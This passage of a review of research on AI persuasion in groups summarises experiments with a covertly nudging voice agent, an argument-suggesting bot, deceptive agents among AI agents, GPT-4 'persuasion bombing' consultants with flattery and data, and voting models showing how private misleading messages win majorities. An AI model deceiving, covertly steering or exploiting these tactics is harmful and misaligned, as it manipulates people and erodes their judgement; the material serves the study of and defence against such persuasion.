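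Many groups had the facts they needed but still chose a worse city. If they had scored each city by the number of advantages they mentioned minus the number of disadvantages, 63% of groups with the model and 60% of those without a facilitator would have chosen the best city.

One likely reason is that every member's own information favoured the same wrong city. These groups started out in agreement, while the members in Córdova and colleagues' experiment started with three different favourites. In Asch's experiments, a single dissenter made others much less likely to go along with the majority, but in these groups nobody had a reason to dissent at the start. Córdova and colleagues also used a newer model, timed its messages to the conversation and had it play devil's advocate, so the starting positions may not explain the whole difference. If they do matter, a group whose members already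 agree with one another would also be harder for an AI to persuade.

### An agent at the table, at its edge or in a side room

Johnson, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *I Felt Bad After We Ignored Her*, came closer to studying persuasion, because their AI agent had a position to promote. They recruited 18 pairs of people who already knew each other. Each pair had three video discussions of about 12 to 15 minutes, in which they played consultants advising a fictional school. Lisa, a voice agent running on GPT-4o, joined them with instructions to nudge them subtly towards a stance they did not know about. For example, when the pair planned a school on Mars, Lisa favoured giving priority to cultural and creative spaces.

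The researchers varied Lisa's prominence by changing where it appeared:

- **At the table:** Lisa appeared alongside the two people and could speak during pauses.
- **At the edge:** Lisa appeared smaller and could hear the discussion, but could only raise a virtual hand until someone invited it in.
- **In a breakout room:** Lisa was absent from the shared discussion, and each person could leave to talk with it alone.

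Participants rated Lisa's influence on their final decision from 0 to 100. The ratings did not differ significantly between the three arrangements, but the conversations differed.

When Lisa was at the table, people challenged it openly, and when one questioned it, the other often joined in. This fits the prediction, drawn from Tomaino's experiments, that people would argue back more in front of a witness. But having a witness also made people more polite. Several participants said they held back because their partner was watching, and pairs invited Lisa to speak during lulls, as they would a quiet colleague, which gave it more chances to push its stance.

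Putting Lisa at the edge reduced its prominence less than one might expect. Most pairs noticed the raised hand, invited Lisa in because they were curious, and left it at the table for the rest of the discussion. Partners often had to negotiate with each other before sending it out again. Some people kept arguing with Lisa after they had agreed with their partner.

In the breakout rooms, people usually asked a specific question and rarely disagreed with the answer, since they could just leave. They then chose what to report back, which let them filter out unhelpful suggestions. But the researchers found that people tended not to notice Lisa's influence when it was agreeing with them. For example, one participant suggested a Japanese tea ceremony for a course on global citizenship. Lisa connected the idea to trade, in line with its instructions to present humanity as one interconnected group,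 and the pair then discussed trade.

Private access also made some discussions more competitive. In one pair, both people asked Lisa for help against the other, and one wanted an argument that would "destroy their reasoning". People often reported only the points that supported their own side, or presented Lisa as agreeing with them when it might not have. Their partner had not heard the conversation, so could not correct them.

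People can't report an influence they don't notice, so the similar self-ratings might hide a stronger effect in the breakout rooms. In support of this, participants who had been given strong preferences said they looked for errors less in the breakout rooms than when Lisa was at the edge. But the effect on the pair could also have been weaker in private, because Lisa's suggestions reached the discussion only if someone repeated them.

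The study cannot settle this, because with only 18 pairs it could have missed small or moderate differences. The participants also argued from preferences the researchers had given them, so it provides little evidence of whether their own opinions changed. The arrangements varied both Lisa's visibility and people's control over it. In the breakout rooms, Lisa could not hear the main discussion, which may have made it less persuasive for reasons unrelated to privacy.

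### Adding arguments to a shared discussion

An AI system can also influence a group by changing which arguments come up. Vuk, Sarasua and Gilardi (2025), in *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions*, tested this in two trials with 1,786 and 2,611 people in the UK. Groups of four or five spent ten minutes discussing in writing whether health care should use AI. After two, five and eight minutes, a program called ArgumentBot, which promoted neither side, asked whether the group had considered a randomly chosen argument that nobody had mentioned. The arguments came from a list of points for and against, which the researchers had compiled from the answers of 66 experts.

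It appeared under the name Alex, with different labels in different groups. The table shows the average number of distinct arguments that the people in each group made, not counting the bot's own posts:

| Label | First trial | Second trial |
|---|---|---|
| No bot | 14.7 | 15.4 |
| Alex | 16.2 | 16.2 |
| Alex (Moderator) | 16.2 | 17.4 |
| Alex (AI Participant) | not tested | 16.4 |
| Alex (AI Moderator) | not tested | 16.6 |

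The bot supplied three arguments per discussion, and people made about one to two more arguments than they did without it. Some people may have repeated what the bot wrote, while others may have thought of something new in response. The counts are approximate because GPT-4o identified the arguments, and human coders agreed with it 80% of the time in a sample. When the researchers analysed individuals rather than groups, the bot had a clear effect as an ordinary participant in the first trial but not in the second.

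Labeling the bot as AI, rather than leaving it covert, made no significant difference to the number of arguments people made. When the bot was called a moderator, its effect per person was 0.23 standard deviations without the label and 0.15 with it. Disclosure may have weakened it somewhat, but the difference is within the margin of error. Calling the bot a moderator rather than an ordinary participant made it significantly more effective only when people did not know it was AI.

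The bot also had drawbacks. In the second trial, when the bot was a moderator, people rated the discussion about 0.19 standard deviations lower on how well it represented different views, with or without the AI label. With every label, they also felt that members had a less equal opportunity to contribute, even though the bot did not change how evenly comments were spread. Vuk and colleagues suggest that its arguments sometimes interrupted the conversation instead of fitting into it.

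These outcomes concern what people said and how they felt about the discussion, so the trials are not evidence of persuasion and do not show that disclosure leaves a persuader's influence on opinions intact. But a persuader could copy the format and suggest missing arguments from one side only. Each suggestion might look helpful, and someone would have to notice the pattern across several posts to realise that the bot was taking sides.

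### Private conversations and deliberative polls

Researchers can also compare opinion changes from separate studies of private and group discussion. Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) did this in *DeliberationBench* using deliberative polls, in which organisers survey a representative sample of citizens and give them balanced information about policy proposals. The citizens discuss the proposals in small groups, question experts who disagree with each other, and then answer the survey again.

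Hewitt and colleagues took 65 proposals from four such polls held in the United States between 2019 and 2023, on subjects such as taxes, voting, energy and the design of chatbots. They then recruited 4,088 Americans for private conversations with one of six AI models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. About three quarters discussed one of the policy topics, and the rest talked about travel as a control group. The models had no instructions to persuade anyone. People used them as discussion partners, talking for about ten minutes on average.

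For each proposal, the researchers compared the average change in opinion after the AI conversations with the average change after the poll. Proposals that gained support in the polls tended to gain it in the AI conversations too. This association was significant for questions about chatbots (*P* = 0.01) and about other policies (*P* = 0.02). The control group showed no such association, so the pattern seems to come from discussing the policies rather than from using a chatbot or answering the survey twice.

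The correlation shows that the two kinds of discussion tend to move average opinion in similar directions on the same proposals, but not that they move it equally far. Suppose that, on a scale from 0 to 10, average opinion on three proposals shifts by +2, +1 and −1 points in a poll and by +0.2, +0.1 and −0.1 points after AI conversations. The correlation is perfect, even though opinion moved ten times as much in the poll.

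Effects on individuals can also differ when the averages are similar. If two people start at 4 and 6, their average rises by one point whether they both end at 6 or one ends at 3 and the other at 9. Something like this may have happened here, since the spread of opinions, measured by the standard deviation, grew by 0.11 points on the questions about policies other than chatbots but shrank by 0.13 in the polls. The average gap between Democrats and Republicans narrowed by 0.31 points in the polls and did not change significantly after the AI conversations.

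Hewitt and colleagues suggest that models may tell people what they want to hear, whereas members of a mixed group hear from people who disagree with them. If so, a private conversation would let each person move further in their own direction. The evidence is tentative, because the spread of views did not grow significantly more after the policy conversations than in the control group (*P* = 0.07).

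Even comparing the sizes of the changes would not isolate the effect of privacy. The polls and the AI conversations took place in different years with different participants, and the polls included briefing materials and experts as well as group discussion. No one in either setting was trying to persuade people to take a particular side.

### The missing experiment

None of these studies randomly assigned people to receive the same persuasive case from the same model in private or in a group. An experiment that did so might ask a model to argue for a proposed tax to groups of four people. Simply moving the model from private chats to a group chat would change two things at once, because group members would also start talking to one another. Five conditions would separate these effects:

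| Condition | What the model does | What the group members do |
|---|---|---|
| Private only | Argues with each person separately | Have no contact |
| Private plus discussion | Argues with each person separately | Also discuss the tax in a chat without the model |
| Shared | Argues in the group chat | Discuss the tax in the same chat |
| Discussion control | Is absent | Discuss the tax |
| No-contact control | Is absent | Have no contact |

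Members can talk among themselves in both the "shared" and "private plus discussion" conditions, so comparing the two would show whether seeing the model's messages to other members makes a difference. Discussion can change opinions without a model, so the model's persuasive effect in each condition would be the change in opinion there minus the change in the discussion control.

The researchers could keep the arguments the same by giving the model a fixed list of accurate claims and requiring it to use all of them in every conversation. Using only accurate claims would also keep the result from depending on whether group members catch false ones. The number of messages is harder to equalise. If each person reads ten messages from the model, someone in a private chat gets ten replies to their own comments, while a member of a four-person chat might get two or three, and the rest would be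 replies to other members. This is part of how the two channels differ, but researchers might still want to measure its effect separately. They could show some people only the model's messages from a group chat. If those readers changed their minds less than the original members had, taking part in the discussion or seeing the others' reactions would explain the gap.

Everyone would report their opinion in a private questionnaire before the conversation, right after it and a month later. The researchers would also record what people said in the chat, to distinguish conformity from persuasion.

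Such an experiment would have to be large. Suppose changes in opinion have a standard deviation of 20 points on a scale from 0 to 100, and the researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point difference between two conditions. If everyone's answers were independent, they would need about 700 people in each condition. In groups of four, that number is multiplied by 1 + 3*ρ*, where *ρ* is the correlation between the answers of people in the same group. With a correlation of 0.2, each condition would need about 1,100 people, or 280 groups, six times as many groups as Córdova and colleagues had per condition.

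The researchers should also vary the opinions that members start with. Four opponents of the tax may reinforce one another's objections, while in an evenly divided group two members can support the model from the start. If the model were less persuasive in a shared chat than in private messages when groups were united, but more persuasive when they were divided, the two effects could cancel out in the average of an experiment that mixed both kinds of group.

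## A voting model of private and public persuasion

Without such an experiment, a mathematical model can at least show how private messages could give a persuader an advantage, and what would remove it. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) describes a sender who wants a receiver to take some action. Before learning the facts, the sender commits to a rule for what to say in each possible situation. The receiver knows the rule and knows that the sender chose it to influence her. When she hears the message, she updates her beliefs rationally.

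In their example, a prosecutor decides which tests to run and which witnesses to question, and must report the results to a judge. The judge knows that 30% of defendants are guilty and convicts whenever guilt seems at least as likely as innocence. By choosing the right investigation, the prosecutor can still get her to convict 60% of defendants.

### One public message

The same numbers can describe a vote. Suppose a proposal is good for the voters with probability 0.3, and a voter approves it if they think it is at least 50% likely to be good. The sender wants every proposal to pass. Out of 1,000 such proposals, 300 are good and 700 are bad.

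If the sender stays silent, voters reject everything. If the sender always tells the truth, the 300 good proposals pass. The best rule is to recommend all 300 good proposals and also 300 of the bad ones, chosen at random, which means recommending a bad proposal with probability 3/7. A voter who hears a recommendation then believes the proposal is good with probability

0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7) = 0.5,

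which is just enough for her to approve. So 600 proposals pass, and the sender wins with probability 0.60. Recommending even one more bad proposal would push the voter's belief below 50%, and she would reject everything. The number of voters makes no difference, because they all hear the same message.

### Private messages to a majority

Suppose there are three voters, a proposal needs two votes to pass, and the sender writes to each voter privately. When the proposal is good, the sender tells all three to approve it. When it is bad, the sender sometimes picks two voters at random and tells them to approve it, and tells the third to reject it.

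Each voter will still follow the recommendations as long as no more than 300 of them are misleading, so the sender can make 900 misleading recommendations across the three voters. Passing a bad proposal requires misleading only two voters, so 450 bad proposals can pass along with the 300 good ones, and the sender wins with probability 0.75. The public message was less efficient because it misled all three voters every time, when two would have been enough.

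The same calculation works for larger groups:

| Voters | Votes needed | Misleading recommendations available | Bad proposals passed | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 900 | 450 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 3 | 1,500 | 500 | 0.80 |
| 101 | 51 | 30,300 | 594 | 0.89 |

In a very large electorate, the sender needs to mislead only about half the voters at a time, so the chance of winning approaches 0.90. In general, with *n* voters, *k* votes needed and a probability *p* that the proposal is good, the sender wins with probability *p*(*n* + *k*)/*k*, up to a maximum of 1. Kerman and Tenev (2024) use this formula in *Pitfalls of Information Spillovers in Persuasion* and note that it also follows from a result by Arieli and Babichenko, discussed below.

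Private messages hurt the voters as a group. If they ignored the sender and rejected everything, they would decide correctly on 700 of 1,000 proposals, and they do equally well with the public message. With private messages, the group of three decides correctly only 550 times, and a very large electorate about 400 times. Each person still casts the correct vote 700 times, so no one would notice the problem from their own record, but the sender has arranged for the voters' mistakes to coincide just often enough to form majorities.

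The advantage of private messages depends on the voting rule. If all three voters have to approve, passing a bad proposal takes three misleading recommendations, so 300 bad proposals pass and the approval rate is 0.60, the same as with public messages. In a large electorate with a two-thirds rule, private messages raise the approval rate to 0.75.

The important feature of unanimity is that every voter has a veto. *Information design for weighted voting* (Kerman and Tenev, 2024) proves that when voters simply follow their own beliefs, public messages are as good as private ones if and only if at least one voter has a veto. The paper's example is the UN Security Council, where a lobbyist gains nothing from private messages on substantive votes, which the permanent members can veto, but might gain from them on procedural votes, which no country can veto.

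### When voters compare messages

The private rule fails if the three voters show one another their messages. The sender tells someone to reject only when the proposal is bad, so the voters can infer from a single such message that it is bad. If the sender had not expected them to share messages, none of the 450 bad proposals would pass, and the chance of winning would fall to 0.30.

A sender who expects voters to compare messages can do better by going back to the public rule, but cannot raise the chance of passing above 0.60. Voters who have seen all the messages share the same belief, and a proposal passes only if they think it is at least 50% likely to be good. Since 30% of proposals are good, rational voters' beliefs must average 30% across all proposals. Their belief can therefore reach 50% for at most 60% of proposals.

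In a group of three, if just two voters compare their messages, they have the same information and vote the same way. Together they are a majority, so the third vote can't change the outcome. The sender can then do no better than if the pair were one person.

More sharing does not always leave the sender worse off, however. Kerman and Tenev show this with nine companies deciding whether to buy a product, where the seller needs five buyers. Each company sees the messages of the companies it is directly linked to. Applied to nine voters and a 0.3 chance that the proposal is good, their results give:

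| Who shares messages | Sender's chance of winning |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.84 |
| Four separate pairs, with one voter alone | 0.80 |
| A ring, in which everyone shares with two neighbours | 0.84 |
| One central voter, who shares with each of the others | 0.78 |
| Everyone | 0.60 |

Pairs limit the sender because each pair votes as a block. Three pairs make six votes, one more than necessary, so some misleading recommendations are wasted. In the ring, each voter has more information than a member of a pair, but no two voters see the same set of messages. When a proposal is bad, the sender can tell two neighbours to reject it. Those two and the voters on either side of them see conflicting recommendations, but the other five don't, and their votes are enough to pass the proposal.

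Kerman and Tenev's *Multi-Channel Bayesian Persuasion* (2021) explains the general principle that the sender can do as well as with fully private messages if no voter sees everything that another voter sees. *Persuasion Gains and Losses from Peer Communication* (2025) likewise finds that a sender can often benefit from extra links, as long as the network still has some bottlenecks in how information spreads.

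The central voter in the table sees all nine messages and always knows when a proposal is bad, but this barely helps the group. She votes against it and shares her own message with the others, but not what she has worked out from theirs. In the ring, four voters likewise know that the proposal is bad and don't warn anyone. In real life, someone who discovers a deception would probably say so, and the warning could travel further than the original message. The results also assume that the sender knows exactly who is linked to whom.

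Haghtalab, Qiao and Yang (2024), in *Leakage-Robust Bayesian Persuasion*, study how many messages can leak before private persuasion loses its advantage, when the sender doesn't know which ones will leak. In some cases, that number grows only with the logarithm of the audience size, so going from a thousand listeners to a million would roughly double it. This is a worst-case result for senders who value each additional convert more than the last. If all the leaked messages reach only one randomly chosen listener, the sender keeps a fixed share of the value of private persuasion, however many leak. A majority vote doesn't fit the types of payoff they study, so these results don't carry over directly to the voting example.

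### What the persuader stands to gain

In the voting example, private messages help because votes beyond a majority have no value to the sender. Arieli and Babichenko (2019), in *Private Bayesian persuasion*, study the general case, in which a sender tries to persuade a group to adopt a product and the sender's payoff depends on who adopts it. They show that when each additional adopter is worth more than the last, the sender should make positive recommendations coincide as much as possible. They also identify the exact conditions under which a public message is best.

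When a seller earns the same amount from every sale and all the customers are alike, private messages earn the seller no more than public ones. The seller can get each customer to buy 600 times out of 1,000, whether they all buy on the same occasions or on different ones.

Private messages do help if customers differ in how sure they need to be before they buy. Suppose Ann buys if the product seems at least 50% likely to be good, but Ben needs 75%. In private, the seller can recommend the product to Ann 600 times and to Ben 400 times, for 1,000 sales. A public message cautious enough for Ben persuades both 400 times, for 800 sales. A less cautious public message persuades only Ann, for 600 sales.

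The seller tailors how cautious the message is to each person, rather than choosing different arguments. The seller can lose its advantage if a buyer shares a private message. If Ben tells Ann that the seller advised him not to buy, she knows that the product is bad and doesn't buy it either. Haghtalab and colleagues describe a similar risk in online advertising, where a customer might share a cautious advertisement that the seller wrote for sceptics.

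### How a second audience affects honesty

A second audience can also change whether a speaker has a reason to tell the truth. *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (Farrell and Gibbons, 1989) studies a speaker who knows the facts but makes no commitment. The speaker can make any claim without penalty and nobody can verify it, which economists call cheap talk. Listeners believe a claim only if the speaker has no reason to lie.

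One of their examples is a firm that wants a good credit rating and low wage demands. It would like to look profitable to the credit-rating agency and poor to the union. The table uses invented numbers to show what the firm gains by telling the truth rather than a lie that its listeners believe:

| The firm is | Agency alone | Union alone | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profitable | +3 | −1 | +2 |
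| Struggling | −1 | +3 | +2 |

In private, a struggling firm would lie to the agency and a profitable firm would lie to the union, so neither listener can trust what the firm says. In public, the firm does better by being honest in both situations, because a lie would hurt it more with one listener than it would help with the other. Farrell and Gibbons call this mutual discipline. Discipline can also be one-sided, when a speaker who is already honest with one audience becomes honest with the other because both are listening.

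A second audience can also make a speaker less honest, which Farrell and Gibbons call subversion. If the firm gained 1 from being honest with the agency in either situation, the agency could believe it in private. But if a profitable firm lost 2 by being honest in front of the union, it would lie in public, and the agency would learn nothing. Similarly, someone writing a letter of recommendation may be less honest if the candidate will read it. But a speaker who has reason to be honest with each audience separately also has reason to be honest with both at once.

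These results suggest that adding listeners will not make a persuader more honest if it wants the same thing from all of them. In the voting example, the sender is tempted to exaggerate to every voter, and more so as the audience grows. A politician who makes opposite promises to liberals and conservatives has more to lose by addressing them together. Battaglini and Makarov, in *Cheap Talk with Multiple Audiences*, tested games of this kind in a laboratory and found that adding a second audience changed communication between the speaker and a listener. They measured how much information people passed on, not persuasion on real issues.

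### How much depends on the assumptions

The voting model assumes that the sender can commit to a rule. Without commitment, a sender who learned that a proposal was bad would recommend it anyway. Voters would expect this and ignore every recommendation, so nothing would pass. Kamenica and Gentzkow argue that commitment is realistic in some settings, such as when prosecutors must disclose evidence by law or researchers must register a drug trial before it starts. They also prove that commitment never hurts a sender who faces a single rational listener.

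Partial commitment can be enough for persuasion. Frechette (2017) presents an experimental design in which the sender's rule binds only with some probability, and otherwise the sender can secretly change the message. In the public version of the voting example, a sender who is free to change the message would recommend every bad proposal. Voters will tolerate recommendations for up to 300 of the 700 bad proposals, so the sender can still win with probability 0.60 if the rule binds at least four times in seven. If it binds less often, voters ignore the recommendations. The operator of an AI system could try to commit by publishing its instructions, but users would also need a way to check that the system follows them.

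The assumption that voters update rationally is more doubtful, since listeners in the debater study were poor at spotting false claims. Voters who believed every recommendation would pass all 1,000 proposals whether the messages were public or private, so the sender would not need private messages. Real persuaders also make arguments instead of just recommending approval or rejection. If a system tells one person that a tax will save money and another that it is fair, the two can compare messages without finding a contradiction.

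The model also assumes that voters don't think about when their vote would be decisive. In the group of three, a voter's choice matters only if the other two disagree. If everyone else follows the sender's advice, this never happens when the proposal is good, because all three voters hear "approve". So a voter who hears "approve" can decide the outcome only when the proposal is bad, and she should vote against it. *Persuading Strategic Voters* (Kerman, Herings and Karos, 2020) shows that under the sender's best private rule, it is in no voter's interest to vote for what seems most likely to be right.

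The sender can get around this by misleading one more voter than necessary, so that no single vote is decisive. With five voters, the sender must mislead four at a time, which lowers the chance of winning from 0.80 to 0.675. With three voters, the sender must mislead all of them and wins no more often than with a public message. With 101 voters, misleading one extra voter lowers the chance of winning very little, and it remains 0.88.

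Voters in large elections may not reason this way. *Social Media and Democracy* (2022), which treats social media as a channel for private persuasion, argues that these voters know their chance of casting the deciding vote is practically zero. The case for private messages is therefore strongest in large electorates, where they also have the greatest advantage in the model. People in a committee or a family are more likely to consider what happens if their vote is decisive.

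Finally, comparing messages protects voters only if they share them freely and honestly. Voters in the example all want the same outcome, so they have no reason to mislead one another. In *Echo Chambers* (2021), a model of voters with different party preferences, people reliably share what they know with those who lean the same way. In *I'd Be Surprisingly Good for You*, a study of Argentina's 2023 election, Egorov, Guriev and colleagues (2025) note that campaign messages spread between real voters. The effect depends on whether people who liked a message are more vocal than those who disliked it.

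If people share messages only within their own camp, the number of separate camps matters more than the number of voters. Members of a camp who see all of one another's messages have the same information, so in the voting example they would vote as a bloc. Millions of voters divided into three equal camps that never talk to each other would be as easy to mislead as three isolated voters, and the sender would win with probability 0.75. With two equal camps, neither has a majority, so the sender would have to mislead both and could win with probability 0.60 at most.

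## Whether people who compare notes catch misleading AI claims

In the voting model, comparing messages exposes a deception because anyone told to reject a proposal knows that it is bad. In real conversations, people don't receive a message that reveals which claims are false. People who compare notes can catch a persuader that tells them different things, such as a chatbot that makes up a new statistic for each user. But if everyone hears the same false statistic, their notes will match, and they may become more confident in it. Someone then has to recognise that the claim is false, say so and convince the others.

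### The chance that somebody notices

The simple case for groups is that more listeners mean more chances to spot a false claim. If each of *n* listeners independently spots it with probability *p*, the chance that at least one does is

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

With *p* at 0.1, that is 10% for one listener, 41% for five and 88% for twenty.

A listener who spots a false claim helps the others only by speaking up. If listeners who spot the claim mention it 30% of the time, each listener has a 3% chance of both spotting and mentioning it, and the chance that at least one of five listeners does both falls to about 14%.

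The formula also assumes that listeners miss different false claims. Members of a group often have similar knowledge, so a claim that fools one of them is likely to fool the rest. Suppose that half of the false claims can't be spotted by anyone in the group, and that each listener has a 20% chance of spotting each of the others. Each person still catches 10% of false claims on average, but even a very large group can't catch more than half.

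| Chance that the group hears an objection | 1 listener | 5 listeners | 20 listeners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent listeners who always speak up | 10% | 41% | 88% |
| Independent listeners who speak up 30% of the time | 3% | 14% | 46% |
| Shared blind spots, always speak up | 10% | 34% | 49% |
| Shared blind spots, speak up 30% of the time | 3% | 13% | 35% |

Deference also breaks the independence assumption. People may check less carefully when they expect others to do it. If five listeners each have a 2% chance of spotting the claim instead of 10%, the chance that at least one spots it is 9.6%, slightly lower than for one careful reader. Someone who has doubts may also drop them after seeing four others accept the claim. But the first person to object may encourage others to voice their own doubts, as dissenters did in Asch's conformity experiments.

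A long message gives listeners more errors to catch. The most persuasive conversations in the *Science* study contained about seven inaccurate claims each. If five independent listeners each had a 10% chance of spotting any given inaccurate claim, the group would catch at least one 97% of the time but miss about four of the seven on average. How far the group is misled then depends largely on whether people who catch one false claim start to doubt the rest. Yeo, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Persuade Humans with Deception?*, report that a plausible overall story persuaded participants even when they distrusted specific details.

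Larger groups also raise more false alarms. If each listener independently has a 5% chance of wrongly objecting to a true claim, a group of five will hear at least one mistaken objection to 23% of true claims, and a group of twenty will hear at least one to 64% of them. The group then has to work out which objections are right.

### Groups with a hidden disinformer

In *Sword and Shield*, Lim, Shi and colleagues (2025) tested how well people identify a group member who uses a language model to help spread disinformation. They adapted the party game Werewolf, in which villagers try to work out which of them is secretly a werewolf. Twenty-five people in Singapore played in five groups of five, each with one secret "disinformer", a moderator whose role everyone knew, and three ordinary users.

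The groups discussed contentious topics, such as euthanasia and foreign workers, on a simulated online forum. The disinformer had to push a particular view and post at least one false statement per round. Each of the five players had a private chatbot and could search the web. After each of the four rounds, they debated who the disinformer was and voted. Each member of the winning side earned about $2.

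| Group | Who received the most votes | What influenced the votes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An innocent user in three rounds, then the disinformer | The innocent user held a minority opinion |
| 2 | The disinformer in three rounds, and a tie in the other | The disinformer posted controversial, off-topic AI text |
| 3 | The disinformer, then three different innocent users | A user proposed voting for a different person each round to guarantee everyone a payout |
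| 4 | Innocent users in every round | A user falsely claimed to be the disinformer |
| 5 | Innocent users in every round | Emotional posts made a user look suspicious |

The disinformer received the most votes in five of the twenty rounds and tied in one more. Players would have done about as well by guessing at random among the four possible suspects, although group 3 had partly stopped trying. Players often judged one another by tone or by how unusual their opinions were, which are weak evidence of whether a statement is true.

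In Group 5, a correct objection failed to persuade the others. In the last round, the disinformer claimed that people's education and later earnings are not correlated. The user whose emotional posts had drawn suspicion said this was wrong and named the disinformer, but the group voted for that user instead.

Checking claims with the chatbot sometimes helped. In group 2, a user asked it whether the disinformer's claims were accurate. The chatbot answered "No", and the user cited this to undermine the disinformer's credibility. Other players pasted in the whole discussion and asked who the disinformer was, but the chatbot's suggestions rarely matched their votes. One player in group 1 disregarded correct suggestions.

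The study had only five groups, so one unusual player could decide a fifth of the results. The players were also acting out roles, and the chatbot ran on an uncensored open model that was weaker than the best commercial models of the time. Everyone knew that someone was lying, which gave them more reason to be suspicious than people usually have online. Reddit users, for example, have failed to notice AI accounts in their own discussions. The study mainly tested whether people could identify a liar. Lim and colleagues measured opinion shifts in eight cases and found only small shifts towards the disinformer's position, in three of them, so people who failed to identify the disinformer were not necessarily persuaded.

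### One deceptive agent among several AI agents

Researchers can run many more trials when all the group members are AI agents. In *When Truth Is Distributed*, Yan, Yue and colleagues (2026) used 120 short stories in which characters move an object from place to place. Each of five agents saw only some of the moves, but together they had enough information to work out where the object ended up. The researchers ran every story with three models, and all five agents in a run used the same model.

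In some runs, all the agents were honest. In others, one agent that had seen the object's last move lied to hide where it was. That agent's vote was not counted in either kind of run. At least three of the other four agents chose the right place in 72.5% of honest runs, but in only 14.2% of runs with a liar. In about half of the failed runs with a liar, a majority chose the wrong place that the liar was promoting. In the rest, the agents did not agree on any place.

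Another agent had also seen the last move and reported it honestly. The remaining three agents mentioned both accounts about equally often, but by the final round, 71% of their statements endorsed the liar's account and 25% endorsed the honest witness's. More discussion did not correct the error, and agents that had been unsure often joined the wrong majority.

In another experiment with GPT-5.5, the liar gave its false account and then left before the discussion. The honest agents kept repeating the lie, and the group found the truth 46.7 percentage points less often than when the same agent left without giving any account.

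Adding onlookers made groups more cautious but no better at finding the truth. Three observers who had seen none of the moves read the discussion and then voted. Most of them voted wrong in 18 runs, compared with 51 for the participants, but most voted right about as often as the participants did (32 runs compared with 31). When observers joined the discussion, wrong majorities across the whole group fell by 90%, but right majorities also became less common. Similarly, the AI companion that kept raising doubts about healthy eating made people harder to persuade, although it had no more information than they did.

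*When collaboration fails* (Kraidia, Qaddara and colleagues, 2026) also found that one persuasive, deceptive agent could mislead a group of AI agents. That agent lowered the group's accuracy by 10–40% and increased agreement on wrong answers by more than 30%. Adding agents or rounds of debate did not reliably help. Letting agents retrieve documents could make the problem worse, because the documents made flawed arguments look more credible.

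These results fit the idea that agents built on the same model tend to misjudge the same things. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested this more directly with panels of AI judges, some instructed to start from a true belief about a topic and others from a false one. Panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4 were not significantly more accurate than panels of three.

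When the judges discussed their answers, those in the minority sometimes switched. In the seven-copy panels, judges who had started from the true belief abandoned a correct minority answer 16.5% of the time, while judges who had started from the false belief abandoned a wrong one only 8.6% of the time. In panels that mixed different models and assigned them different personal backgrounds, judges abandoned correct minority answers 11.1% of the time and wrong ones 27.8% of the time, so discussion favoured the truth. The experiment doesn't show whether the models or the backgrounds made the difference.

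None of this shows how groups of people would do, and Yan and colleagues warn against applying their findings to human groups. People know different things, can look up a fact or ask someone who was there, and often remember who has misled them before. The agents in the object stories could rely only on one another's accounts, and the liar was one of only two agents with the crucial information. But people have reasons to stay silent that these agents lacked, such as not wanting to embarrass a friend.

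### Questioning a model in the same chat

A person alone with a model can try to catch a false claim by asking the model to justify it. Walsh, in *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users*, describes a study of 72 Boston Consulting Group employees who tried this with GPT-4 while analysing a fictitious company's clothing brands to recommend one for investment. The researchers logged 4,339 prompts. Stackpole (2026), in *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks*, says the study had 244 consultants, so the 72 may be the ones who questioned the model's answers.

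When consultants questioned a recommendation, GPT-4 usually defended it, and escalated as they persisted. It started by adding statistics and analysis to support its original conclusion. If they pressed further, it apologised, flattered them and assured them of its effort, but did not change its conclusion. After that, it used a wider mix of appeals to its credibility, to logic and to its rapport with the user. The researchers call this "persuasion bombing". *Validating LLM Output?*, MIT Sloan Management Review's summary of the study, warns that large volumes of unrequested data could overwhelm users and lead them to override their own expert judgement.

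Downes (2026), a writer on education and technology, points out that GPT-4 dates from 2023 and doubts that the business case had a correct answer. If it had none, the model may not have been failing to admit a mistake when it defended its recommendation. Walsh describes how the model argued but not how often it changed a consultant's mind, so it is unclear how well the tactics worked.

Even so, there is a good reason not to rely on a model's defence of its own claim. A check is useful only if its result depends on whether the claim is true. Suppose someone thinks a claim is 50% likely to be true, and the model would defend it 95% of the time if it were true and 90% of the time if it were false. Hearing the defence should raise their confidence only to 51%. If they instead consult an outside source that would confirm 90% of true claims but only 20% of false ones, a confirmation should raise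 it to 82%. Even a long and confident defence may therefore be almost no evidence that a claim is true.

The researchers recommend checking facts outside the chat. They also suggest that companies run "judge agents", separate AI systems that criticise a model's output. Results from AI panels suggest that a judge agent would be more useful if built on a different model from the one it criticises.

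### Two AI debaters on opposite sides

A person can also hear objections from a second AI system that argues the other side. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested this with 68 people and 121 claims about COVID-19. Half the participants held mainstream views about the disease and half were sceptical. They judged whether each claim was true before and after three rounds of conversation, either with two GPT-4o debaters on opposite sides or with one GPT-4o adviser. The adviser argued for the right answer about half the time. The study measured how accurately people judged the claims, including how often an adviser persuaded them of something false.

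Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with two debaters and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with one adviser. The average for the adviser hides two large, opposite effects:

| The adviser argued for | The participant started with | Participants who ended with the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| The right answer | The right answer | 89.6% |
| The right answer | The wrong answer | 74.7% |
| The wrong answer | The right answer | 49.3% |
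| The wrong answer | The wrong answer | 18.9% |

Half of the participants who started with the right answer gave it up when the adviser argued against it. When the rows are weighted by number of sessions, people ended up right 84% of the time with an adviser who argued for the truth, 37% with one who did not, and 70% with two debaters. If people responded the same way to other advisers, a single adviser would be better than two debaters only if it argued for the truth more than about 70% of the time.

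The advantage of debate was clearest among people with mainstream views, who ended up 15.2 percentage points more accurate with two debaters than with one adviser. Among sceptics the difference was 4.7 points and not statistically significant.

Carro and colleagues found a similar pattern with human judges and less familiar subjects, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. They recruited 507 people across several experiments and used Claude Opus 4.5 as the debater or adviser. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after people read a debate, and went from 51.3% to 48.8% after a conversation with one adviser. Part of the gain from debate may be due to the low starting accuracy, since random guessing is right half the time.

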